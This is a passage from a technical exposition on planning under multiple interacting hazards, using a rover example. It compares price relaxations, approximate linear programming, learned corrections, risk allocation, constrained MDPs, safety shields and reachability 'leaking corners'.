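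A constant price causes a larger error because it enforces the limit only on average over time. Suppose 20 parts break at once, each repair saves 10 only if it happens immediately, and nothing needs repair afterwards. The rover can make one immediate repair, so it can save 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, raising the price by 1 adds 100 to the bound, because the discounted price is added back at every step, and removes at most 20 from the models' total savings. The best constant price is therefore zero, which gives a bound of 200. A price of 10 at the first step and zero later gives the correct value of 10.

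Adelman and Mersereau (2008), in *Relaxations of Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, showed that this kind of error can be arbitrarily large. Zhang restates their example, which has $N$ identical parts. At the first step, each part could earn 1 by using two units of a resource, but only one unit is available, so no part can act. From the second step on, there is nothing to earn, and each part releases an unneeded unit at every step. A positive constant price would add the value of that surplus to the bound at each of these steps. If $\gamma$ is at least 2/3, the best constant price is zero and the bound is $N$, although the true value is 0. Zhang shows that letting the price change over time reduces the bound to 1/2 for any $N$.

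Sometimes the price must depend on events as well as time. Zhang studies problems where the parts share a random signal, such as the weather. If prices depend on the signal's whole history, the bound and the resulting policy become nearly optimal, relative to the total, as the number of parts grows, but if prices depend only on the current signal, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of parts. For a rover, this suggests that a repair slot in the third week of a dust storm may need a different price from one on the first day.

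*Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) proposes tightening such bounds with an information relaxation, which lets the planner see future random events but penalizes it for using that knowledge. The resulting bound can be tighter than the one obtained from a price, but it takes more computation.

Prices correct only for competition and disagreement. If heat wears out the wheels, or two broken transmitters cost more than the sum of their separate costs, the small models leave out that effect, and changing the prices can't add it.

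### Fitting a weighted sum of small functions

Approximate linear programming can include those effects. It keeps an additive value function but fits all the terms together, using the joint model's dynamics and rewards. The terms may overlap, so the sum can have one term for battery temperature, one for wheel damage and a third for the two combined.

The method starts from an exact linear program for an MDP. Suppose a function $V$ satisfies

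$$V(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

for every state and action. Then $V$ is at least as large as the optimal value function everywhere. The optimal value function also satisfies these constraints, so it is the smallest function that does, and a linear program can find it by minimising a weighted average of $V$ over the states. This program has one unknown per state, or 2.3 million for the joint rover model.

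The approximate version replaces $V(s)$ with $\sum_j w_j \phi_j(s)$. The modeller chooses the functions $\phi_j$, each depending on only a few variables, and the program finds the weights $w_j$. A few hundred or thousand weights may be enough. If one of the functions is constant, the program always has a solution. Guestrin and colleagues note that the method does not in general guarantee the quality of the resulting policy.

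The weights used to average the states can determine the solution of the approximate program, whereas in the exact program they don't matter as long as they are positive. If, in the two-transmitter example, the penalty is incurred immediately and the mission then ends, the constraints only require each estimate to be at least the true value. The estimate is a constant plus one term for each transmitter.

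| Transmitters out of action | True value | Estimate if "neither" has more weight than "both" | Estimate if "both" has more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Main only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | −100 | 0 | −100 |

If the weights reflect how often each state occurs, the program leaves out the joint penalty, as the separate models did. If they emphasise the dangerous state, it values that state correctly but overvalues a healthy rover by 100. Adding one function that equals 1 when both transmitters are out, and 0 otherwise, makes all four estimates exact under either set of weights. The choice of functions therefore matters more than the fitting, and the modeller has to know which interactions to include.

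### Compressing the constraints

The approximate program has few unknowns but has a constraint for every pair of state and action, which makes 11.5 million constraints for the rover. Guestrin and colleagues' main contribution is a way to replace these constraints with a much smaller set that has exactly the same effect.

For a given action, the constraints require that the right-hand side not exceed the left in any state, so only the state with the largest excess needs checking. Because the rewards, the dynamics and the functions each involve few variables, the excess is a sum of terms that also involve few variables, and variable elimination can find its maximum without listing the states.

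Suppose the variables battery, dust and wheels have two levels each, and that for some choice of weights the excess is the sum of a battery–wheels term and a dust–wheels term.

| Term | Wheels sound | Wheels worn |
|---|---|---|
| Battery normal | −3 | −2 |
| Battery cold | −1 | 2 |
| Panels clean | 1 | −4 |
| Panels dusty | 0 | −1 |

Dust appears only in the last two rows, so the planner can eliminate it by keeping the larger entry in each column, 1 for sound wheels and −1 for worn ones. Eliminating the battery in the same way leaves −1 and 2. Adding the results gives 0 for sound wheels and 1 for worn ones. The largest excess is therefore 1, in the state with worn wheels, a cold battery and dusty panels. This is above zero, so the program has to reject these weights.

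These maxima depend on weights that aren't yet known, so they can't be computed in advance. Instead, the program introduces a new unknown for each maximum and requires it to be at least as large as every option. This takes four inequalities for the dust, four for the battery and two for the wheels, for a total of ten, compared with eight in the original list. With ten levels per variable, however, the count is 210 instead of 1,000. For a chain of ten such variables, it is 910 instead of ten billion.

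In the rover example, every term also includes the cell. With one function for each combination of cell and hazard level, elimination needs 14,800 inequalities per action instead of 2.3 million. Adding functions for each pair of neighbouring hazards, in the order battery, wheels, dust, radio, raises the number to 82,800.

The number of inequalities depends on the order of elimination. Starting with the wheels in that chain would link the battery to the dust and require 192,000 inequalities in the first step alone. Finding the best order is a hard problem, but good rules of thumb exist.

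The method's computation grows exponentially with the largest number of other variables the planner must consider at once when eliminating a variable. If the modeller includes functions for all six pairs of rover hazards, eliminating any hazard involves the other three, and the first step alone needs 2.3 million inequalities per action, so compression saves nothing. Six separate pair models are still small because each is solved without the others, but a jointly fitted sum stays easy to compute only if the interactions are sparse.

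The dynamics can also make the tables grow exponentially. In Guestrin and colleagues' "reverse star" test network, every machine can influence a central one, so the central machine's prospects depend on all the others. In their version, though, only one randomly selected neighbour affects the central machine at each step. They solved the problem in polynomial time by storing rules under which a neighbour matters only when selected. A rover's battery might similarly depend on dust only at night, when the heater is running.

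### The network experiments

Guestrin and colleagues tested their algorithms on the ring of computers and on networks of other shapes. The administrator could reboot one machine per step, and the discount factor was 0.95. The experiments date from 2003 and ran on workstations with processors of about 400 megahertz, so the running times are now only of historical interest.

For a ring of $n$ machines, the compressed program grows roughly as $n^2$, while the explicit one grows as $n 2^n$. With four machines, the compressed program was larger, with 204 constraints compared with 80 in the explicit one. With 20 machines, the explicit program would have had 22 million constraints.

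They could compute the true optimum only for networks of up to ten machines. On these they tested their second algorithm, approximate policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. For a star-shaped network with a server and up to six clients, using one function per machine gave values with a relative error of 12 per cent, but the resulting policy was still optimal. For a ring of eight machines, using functions of neighbouring pairs gave values that were off by about 10 per cent and a policy that lost 6 per cent relative to the optimum.

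Linear programming was more practical than policy iteration. With functions of three neighbouring machines, it ran faster and produced better policies than policy iteration did with functions of one machine. This supports using computation for richer functions instead of a more elaborate fitting method, at least when the interactions are local.

For larger networks, variable elimination can find the largest gap $\varepsilon$ between the two sides of the Bellman equation, which bounds the policy's loss by $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a gap of 0.1, the loss is at most 3.8. In tests, the gap grew very slowly with the size of the network. This check is useful for hazards because it covers every joint state, including ones that a simulation would almost never reach. But it covers only what the joint model contains, so a team that left out the effect of heat on the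 wheels would get a reassuringly low bound that ignores that effect.

### When the cheaper bound is enough

Later work compared linear programming with prices for problems where parts compete for a resource. Both methods give an upper bound on the optimal value, and linear programming with one function per part gives a bound at least as tight from the chosen starting point. In individual states, however, the price bound can be tighter. *Electronic Companion to “Relaxations of Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs”* (Adelman and Mersereau, 2008) gives a small example where the average bound is 1 with linear programming and 1.24 with prices, but in one state the linear programming bound is 1 and the price bound is 0.6.

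The tighter bound is much harder to compute than the price, which requires only the separate models. The usual method, which Zhang describes, is to solve the program with a few constraints, search for an omitted constraint that the solution violates, add it and repeat. In general, each search is NP-hard.

With a single repair slot, only one part can be active per step. Adelman and Mersereau prove that the two bounds are then equal if the best price is positive, so the extra effort does not tighten the bound. Zhang extends this result to any fixed number of slots, several kinds of repair and the airline problem. Under broader conditions, the difference between the bounds stays below a constant as the number of parts grows, although that constant can grow exponentially with the planning horizon. The journal version of this work, *On the Strength of Relaxations of Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic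 Programs*, concludes that the bounds are often close if not identical.

Two equal bounds can both be far from the truth. In the example with $N$ parts, Zhang finds that the ordinary linear program gives a bound within 1.5 of $N$, although the true value is 0. The bound falls to 0 only if the program leaves out combinations of states that can never occur. Chen and Peng (2025) note that the error of either method is still difficult to describe for general systems.

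A rover team should therefore put a price on the shared resource when hazards only compete for it, and use linear programming only when one hazard changes another's dynamics or costs.

### Learning a correction

All these methods require a model that someone can write down. If the team has only a simulator, it can train a neural network to predict how far the combined values are from the truth. Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Utility Decomposition with Deep Corrections for Scalable Planning under Uncertainty*, write the corrected value as

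$$Q(s,a) \approx f\big(Q_1(s_1,a), \dots, Q_n(s_n,a)\big) + \delta(s,a),$$

where $f$ is the sum or the minimum and $\delta$ is the output of the network. The idea comes from engineering design, where a cheap simulation plus a learned correction often replaces an expensive one.

Training adjusts only the correction and keeps the separate values fixed. After each simulated step, the algorithm compares the corrected value of the action with the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. On the slope, the summed value of waiting is 0, but the best exit afterwards is worth −10. Repeated updates would move the correction for waiting towards −10. Where the summed values are already right, the correction should stay near zero, so the network has less to learn than if it had to learn the values from scratch.

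Bouton and colleagues tested this on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk with up to ten pedestrians and an obstacle that hid part of the view. Every half second the car could brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate. It received a reward of 1 for getting across, −1 for a collision and 0 if it took longer than 20 seconds. The discount factor of 0.99 was the only incentive to hurry.

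They compared three approaches, using one million training samples for each. In the first, they trained a network on the full problem, with 22 inputs for the positions and speeds of the car and ten pedestrians. In the second, they trained a network to avoid a single pedestrian and combined its values for the ten pedestrians by taking the sum or the minimum. In the third, the corrected version, they used half the samples to train the single-pedestrian network and half to train the correction. For each approach, they tried many training settings, tested each resulting policy in 1,000 simulated crossings, and looked for the fastest policy with no collisions.

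| Method | Average crossing time | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10.06 s | 9.84 s |
| Minimum | 9.65 s | 8.38 s |
| Network trained on the full problem | 10.70 s | (none) |

The correction saved 1.27 seconds with the minimum but only 0.22 seconds with the sum. Switching from the sum to the minimum, which takes no training, saved 0.41 seconds, more than correcting the sum did. Even without a correction, both rules beat the network trained on the full problem, which suggests that a million samples were too few for it to learn the task well. With many more samples, it might have caught up.

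Correction also shrank or eliminated the zones past the crosswalk where the car sometimes braked needlessly. The best correction for the minimum needed almost no random exploration, whereas the best full network spent half its training gradually reducing its share of random actions.

The experiment covers only some of the interactions that a sum can miss. The simulated pedestrians walked independently of one another, so the experiment does not test how well a learned correction handles hazards that physically affect each other. The correction mainly had to fix the way the values were combined. For example, the sum counts the reward for crossing once per pedestrian, and each separate value is calculated as if the car will afterwards avoid only that pedestrian.

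### What 1,000 clean runs establish

A policy with no collisions in 1,000 independent runs probably has a low collision rate, but the rate could still be unacceptable. The upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, is about 0.3 per cent, or one collision in 330 crossings. A policy that collides on average once in 1,000 crossings has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a collision. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a collision.

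Bouton and colleagues chose the policies using the same runs that they report, which further weakens the evidence. If a team tests 20 policies that each collide in 0.3 per cent of crossings, the chance that at least one finishes its runs without a collision is about 64 per cent. A fresh set of runs for the chosen policy would remove this bias. The runs also do not show how the policies would handle pedestrians who behave differently from the simulated ones, and the simulated pedestrians moved less erratically in the tests than in training.

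Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof the correction converges at all, let alone to the right answer, and they rely on the experiment. They suggest penalising large corrections if the designer trusts the original values. This would limit the damage from a badly trained network, but it would also limit how much the correction could change the decision when hazards really do interact.

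Other systems learn the separate values jointly instead of correcting them afterwards. Chen and Peng describe a common design for teams of agents, in which training uses information about the whole team, and each agent then acts on its own value function. This design assumes that the agents' individually best actions also make up the best joint action, which Chen and Peng say recent research has begun to question. The design suits a rover's hazards poorly, because the best direction can differ across four hazard models, but the rover can move in only one direction at a time.

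For rare hazards, the main obstacle is a lack of training data. If two failures coincide once in a million steps, there is a 61 per cent chance that 500,000 training samples contain no example of them together. The correction's output for that state is then a guess based on other states. To supply examples, the team can start some runs with both failures present, as in testing, or from states found by a search for dangerous coincidences.

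## Keeping total risk within a limit

A corrected sum gives a better estimate of expected cost, but a rover team may instead have to keep the probability of failure under a fixed limit, as Lamarre and colleagues did for their lunar rover. One sum works for this purpose however the hazards depend on each other. Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

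$$P(F_1 \text{ or } F_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } F_n) \;\le\; \sum_i P(F_i).$$

The sum counts every outcome with a failure at least once, and outcomes with several failures more than once, so it can overestimate the total risk but never underestimate it.

Suppose each of the rover's four hazards has a 0.25 per cent chance of ending the mission on a given drive. Adding these risks gives an upper bound of 1 per cent. If the hazards are independent, the true risk is 1 − 0.9975⁴, or about 0.996 per cent. If a common cause makes all four failures always happen together, it is 0.25 per cent. With $n$ hazards, the bound is at most $n$ times the true risk, because the true risk is at least as large as the largest single one. When the individual risks are large, the bound can exceed 100 per cent, which makes it useless.

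The inequality also applies to repeated risks. A mission of 200 drives with four hazards has 800 chances to fail, so a total limit of 1 per cent leaves an average of 0.00125 per cent for each.

### One policy for every probability

All the probabilities in the sum must be for the policy that the rover will carry out. When the rover waits on the slope, each model gives a risk of zero because each assumes a different exit, yet one of the two failures is certain. This doesn't contradict Boole's inequality, which applies only to probabilities under the same policy. A sum of separately minimised risks can be too low, just as a sum of separately optimal values can be too high, so it can't be used as an upper limit on the total risk.

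The safest remedy is to fix the combined policy first and then estimate each hazard's probability under it. Another is to compute the highest failure probability in each hazard model over all the policies the rover might follow. The sum of these worst cases is an upper bound on the total risk, whatever the rover does. But if the rover is free to drive over a ledge, the worst case is 100 per cent, so the planner has to rule out such moves beforehand.

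Each hazard's failure probability must also account for the effects of the other hazards. Boole's inequality holds however the failures depend on each other, but it doesn't correct errors in the individual probabilities. For example, a wheel model that averages over temperature gives the wrong risk for a hot rover.

### Dividing the limit among the hazards

A team can divide a total risk limit of 1 per cent among the hazards however it likes, as long as the shares add up to no more than 1 per cent. Risk allocation aims to choose these shares well. Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams introduced it in 2008 and later developed it with Lars Blackmore. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares it to dividing a limited resource.

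Suppose that limiting the risk of wheel failure to $\delta$ per cent takes $25/\delta$ minutes of slower driving, while limiting the risk from each of the other three hazards to $\delta$ per cent takes only $1/\delta$ minutes.

| Hazard | Equal share | Delay | Best share | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0.25% | 100 min | 0.625% | 40 min |
| Battery, dust and radio (each) | 0.25% | 4 min | 0.125% | 8 min |
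| Total | 1% | 112 min | 1% | 64 min |

With equal shares, moving a hundredth of a percentage point of risk from dust to the wheels saves nearly four minutes of careful driving and adds about ten seconds of care with dust. Moving more risk keeps reducing the total delay until a further move would add as much time as it saves, which happens at the shares in the fourth column. The delay is then 43 per cent shorter than with equal shares, under the same total limit.

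Most of the research on risk allocation concerns vehicles that have to stay clear of boundaries while their position is uncertain. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, give the standard formula. If the position error towards a boundary follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then keeping the risk of crossing at or below $\gamma$ requires a planned distance of at least

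$$\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The distance is 2.33$\sigma$ for a risk of 1 per cent and 3.72$\sigma$ for 0.01 per cent.

This formula shows why equal shares are wasteful. Ten boundaries and ten time steps give 100 constraints, so a 1 per cent limit allows each a risk of 0.01 per cent. If the vehicle comes near a boundary only once, the other 99 shares go to constraints it was unlikely to violate. It stays 3.72$\sigma$ from that boundary when 2.33$\sigma$ would have been enough, and its real risk is about a hundredth of what the team was willing to accept.

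Iterative risk allocation reassigns unused shares of the risk limit. The planner starts with equal shares and finds the best plan for them. It then takes risk away from the constraints that don't restrict the plan, divides it evenly among those that do, and plans again (*Chance-Constrained Gaussian Mixture Steering to a Terminal Gaussian Distribution*, 2024). *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compared equal and iterative allocation on a system that had to stay within a right and a top boundary, with a total limit of 3 per cent. The true probability of failure was far below the limit with equal shares and very close to it with iterative allocation. The reallocation did not worsen the plan's objective value.

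Barbosa and Löfberg choose the shares within the planning problem, along with how the vehicle will correct its course after a disturbance. Optimising both freely is intractable, so the planner picks from correction rules prepared in advance. In their example, an unmanned vehicle has to stay inside one region, keep out of another, respect the limits of its controls and finish in a target area. Each requirement has its own permitted risk.

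In all these methods the shares constrain a single plan, which is what makes the total valid.

### Limits inside the decision process

For an MDP, the usual way to impose such limits is a constrained MDP. It keeps the ordinary reward and adds, for each hazard $i$, an expected cost that must not exceed $d_i$. A linear program can solve it exactly. Its unknowns $x(s,a)$ are the expected discounted numbers of times that the rover takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the program is

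$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C_i(s,a) \le d_i \ \text{ for each } i,$$

together with one equation per state to ensure that the rover leaves each state as often as it arrives there, allowing for the start and for discounting.

Each limit adds a single constraint. The program for the joint rover model has 11.5 million unknowns and 2.3 million state equations, and limits on all four hazards add only four constraints. A fifth hazard with ten levels adds one more limit but multiplies the unknowns and the state equations by ten. The limits therefore add little to the program's size, which still depends mainly on the number of joint states. If only the total risk matters, the team can replace the separate limits with one limit on the sum across hazards, and the program then finds the best allocation among them.

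Discounting loosens a risk limit for later failures. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a discounted limit of 1 per cent would permit a 7.5 per cent chance of losing the rover 200 steps ahead. If the limit is meant as a probability, each failure should count in full over a mission of fixed length.

The best policy may also be random. Suppose a direct route is worth 10 but has a 2 per cent chance of destroying the rover, while a detour is worth 4 and is safe. Under a limit of 1 per cent, the best policy is to choose between them by tossing a coin, which gives an average value of 7 and an average risk of 1 per cent. On any given drive, though, the risk is either 2 per cent or zero, so a team that takes the limit to apply to each drive would not accept this policy.

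For larger problems, the planner can put a penalty on each limited quantity, as it did for the repair slot. It solves the resulting ordinary MDP, then raises the penalty on any quantity that exceeds its limit and lowers the other penalties. While the penalties are fixed, it can use separate hazard models, though these introduce errors. In the example with two routes, the right penalty is 3 per percentage point of risk. The rover always takes the direct route if the penalty is lower and never takes it if the penalty is higher, so a planner that keeps adjusting the penalty can switch back and forth between the routes.

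Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, report that learning with Lagrange multipliers, the weights that penalize risk, is often unstable in practice because the policies are not yet optimal and the multipliers are inaccurate. Jamgochian (2024), in *Planning Under Uncertainty in Safety-Critical Systems*, combined these multipliers with tree search for problems with partly hidden states and continuous variables, but found that the method still handled only fairly small problems. Jamgochian then had the search choose among ready-made controllers instead of single moves. If every controller keeps within the constraints, the combined plan does too, even when the search stops early. For the rover, a controller might drive to the next sunny cell by a route the team has already checked against all four hazards.

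### Filters that block unsafe actions

Some teams want to rule out certain failures instead of limiting their average probability. A safety filter does this without changing the planner. It checks each proposed action and replaces any that would compromise safety (*A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, 2026). A good filter keeps the vehicle within a set of states from which it can stay safe forever, because a state can be harmless in itself and still leave no way to avoid a later accident.

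For MDPs, such a filter is often a shield, which removes unsafe actions before the planner chooses. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, compute the probability that each action leads to a violation and block actions that are too risky compared with the safest one available. A shield that covers every state grows exponentially with the number of variables, so they compute it while the system is running, only for states that the system could soon reach. They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake.

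The saving for the rover would be large at first. Within three steps it can reach at most 25 cells, and each hazard can take at most seven levels (six for dust), so there are at most about 51,000 joint states, or 2 per cent of the full model. But a fifth hazard would multiply that number by up to seven, and looking only three steps ahead would miss a danger that takes four steps to develop.

A factored shield keeps one small shield per hazard, and the rover may take an action only if all four allow it. This needs 72,000 yes-or-no entries instead of 11.5 million. Some safety rules split naturally this way. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in their survey of robot teams, *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, that each robot can check its own speed limit and its distance from obstacles, but whether the robots avoid each other and stay in radio contact depends on their joint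 state.

Factored shields can fail immediately or after a delay. Suppose the battery is nearly frozen and the only sun is to the east, across sharp gravel. The battery shield allows only east and the wheel shield allows everything except east, so no action is left, just as a veto with strict thresholds can rule out every action. Könighofer and colleagues compare each action with the safest one, which prevents this within a single shield because the safest action always passes, but four shields can each have a different safest action and so can still block every action between them.

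The delayed failure is harder to notice because both shields allow every action that leads to it. On the slope, both allow waiting, because each hazard, considered alone, has a safe exit afterwards. One step later, the radio shield allows only left and the wheel shield allows only right, so no action satisfies both.

Shields that allow a small risk also need a limit on the total risk. If each of four shields permits a 0.01 per cent chance of immediate failure at every step, Boole's inequality puts the chance of any failure over 200 steps at no more than 8 per cent.

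### Leaking corners

The delayed failure has a name in reachability analysis, the branch of control theory that computes the states from which a vehicle can no longer avoid an unsafe region. In a simple example, a vehicle small enough to treat as a point can't stop and can move at most one metre sideways for each metre forward. Ahead of it are two boulders, each four metres wide, side by side and touching.

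If only the left boulder were there, a vehicle heading for its middle would need two metres to get around it. The unsafe region, from which a crash is unavoidable, would be a triangle four metres wide and two metres deep. The right boulder alone has an identical triangle, so the two together cover 8 square metres. With both boulders present, a vehicle heading for the point where they touch needs four metres. The unsafe region is then a triangle eight metres wide and four metres deep, which covers 16 square metres. Analysing the boulders separately misses half of this region, and the missing area is called a "leaking corner". A vehicle heading for the same point from three metres away can avoid the left boulder by going right or the right boulder by going left, but either way it will hit the other one.

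*Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) shows when separately computed regions combine exactly. A single square obstacle is the overlap of a north–south strip and an east–west strip. To avoid the square at a given moment, the vehicle only has to be outside one strip, so one of the two small models contains a suitable manoeuvre and the combination is exact. For a simple car with a position and a heading, solving the full problem took about 80 minutes, solving the two small problems took about 30 seconds, and the results were indistinguishable.

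With two obstacles, the vehicle has to avoid both, and the manoeuvres from the two models may conflict. The models can then be combined exactly if each has its own controls, but generally not if they share them. The models of a rover's hazards share controls, because all the hazards depend on the same drive.

*Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) defines a leaking corner as any state where the combined value differs from the true one, and traces it to this mismatch between controls. The mismatch can also affect goals. Suppose a robot with a top speed of one metre per second must reach a target three metres east and four metres north. The eastward model gives three seconds and the northward model four, so the combined answer is four seconds. The robot needs five, because it can't go at full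 speed in both directions at once.

### Repairing the corners

One repair, proposed by He and colleagues, is to recompute only the affected states. They prove a condition that every leaking corner must meet, use it to find suspect states, and update the values there. The results are accurate even if the initial search misses some corners. Each recomputed state includes all the variables, so the saving depends on how many states are recomputed. For the two boulders, the corner is as large as everything the separate analyses found.

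A repair that takes less computation is to enlarge the unsafe region until it is certain to include the corners. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) describes decompositions of this kind for systems with linear dynamics. They preserve the safety guarantee and substantially reduce the computation, but they also make the vehicle avoid some safe states.

Choi and colleagues apply a similar idea to aircraft. They first simulate three air taxis, which can't stop in mid-air. Any two of them could avoid each other from their starting states, but when all three take evasive action, they still come closer than the required distance. Choi and colleagues propose that each aircraft have at most one other so close that avoiding it takes cooperation. All the others must stay far enough away to keep clear whatever that aircraft does.

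With a required separation of 2,200 feet, this conflict range is 4,600 feet, so the rule reserves more than four times the area that the separation alone would require around each aircraft. It also protects the aircraft only from its own conflicts, so its neighbours' manoeuvres may still interfere with one another. Ruling that out for every combination remains an open problem.

Choi and colleagues therefore use the range to guide training. The aircraft learn their routes by trial and error and are penalised when more than one neighbour is approaching within the conflict range, while a filter deals with the most urgent pair. The researchers compared this with training that used neither the filter nor the penalty.

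| Simulated traffic | Training | Mean travel time | Time steps with a near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight aircraft merging | No filter or penalty | 676 s | 0.055% |
| Eight aircraft merging | Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% |
| Sixteen aircraft crossing | No filter or penalty | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Sixteen aircraft crossing | Filter and penalty | 661 s | 0.056% |

Travel was about a third faster in both cases, so avoiding conflicts early didn't slow travel. Near-collisions fell by more than half when the routes merged, but hardly at all when they crossed. The formal guarantee covers only pairs, and these results show that the lack of a guarantee beyond pairs matters.

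Learning the safe set for all the vehicles together would avoid the corners but lose the guarantee. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) discusses filters that use learned safety values and had no violations in two case studies, but cautions that a learned approximation doesn't automatically carry the guarantees of the exact values.

### Mutual safety closure

*Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which separate safety checks do combine. Omega-regular objectives are a broad class of requirements on endless runs, such as returning to a charging station again and again or never entering a crater. In this framework, each objective has its own agent and policy, and a scheduler picks which agent moves at each step.

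A scheduler that alternates between agents can fail even without any danger. Suppose a robot has to visit a room on the left and a room on the right. If two agents take turns, each moving the robot towards a different room, it goes back and forth in the corridor forever. Choosing the agent at random solves this, because sooner or later one agent gets enough turns in a row to reach its room.

Randomly choosing which agent is in control doesn't help with safety. Suppose one agent must keep the robot out of a certain place, and the other would enter it on every second visit to a junction. If each agent is equally likely to be in control at each visit, the chance of staying out for 20 visits is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1 per cent. In the method of Avni and colleagues, every agent therefore sends the set of moves that are safe for its objective at each step, and the agent in control must choose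 a move that appears in every set.

Avni and colleagues require the objectives to be mutually safety-closed so that the intersection is never empty. This means that if a path so far can be continued to satisfy the first objective, and can also be continued to satisfy the second, then some single continuation satisfies both. Waiting on the slope violates this condition because one continuation saves the link and another saves the wheels, but none saves both. The position three metres from the boulders also violates it. They prove that when the condition holds, the robot can't run out of safe moves, and sharing the safe sets keeps every safety objective satisfied. The agents' policies then only have to achieve the remaining goals.

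The condition is an assumption about the problem, so a team has to establish that it holds before relying on the result. The framework also separates the objectives but not the state. All the agents plan on the same graph, which for the rover would need a node for every joint state. Moves on the graph have no random outcomes.

If the condition fails, a planner can remove states from the intersection, the set of joint states that are safe in every hazard model, until it is safe. The planner removes any state where no action is certain to stay in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. On the slope, this removes the state that follows waiting, so the shield then blocks waiting. The method finds every state in the model's intersection that has no safe action, but it has to go through the joint states. At one bit per state, the four-hazard rover needs 288 kilobytes and about a second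 per sweep. With seven hazards, it needs 288 megabytes, which is still manageable, but a sweep takes about seven hours. At that size, a team may prefer to enlarge the unsafe region, even though the rover will sometimes refuse a safe drive.

Some hazards can't be ruled out with certainty, however much computing is done. Dust can settle on the panels whatever the rover does, so if the worst dust level counts as unsafe, no action is certain to avoid it and trimming removes every state. The team then has to set a probability limit for dust, and can reserve the shield for dangers the rover can rule out, such as driving over a ledge.
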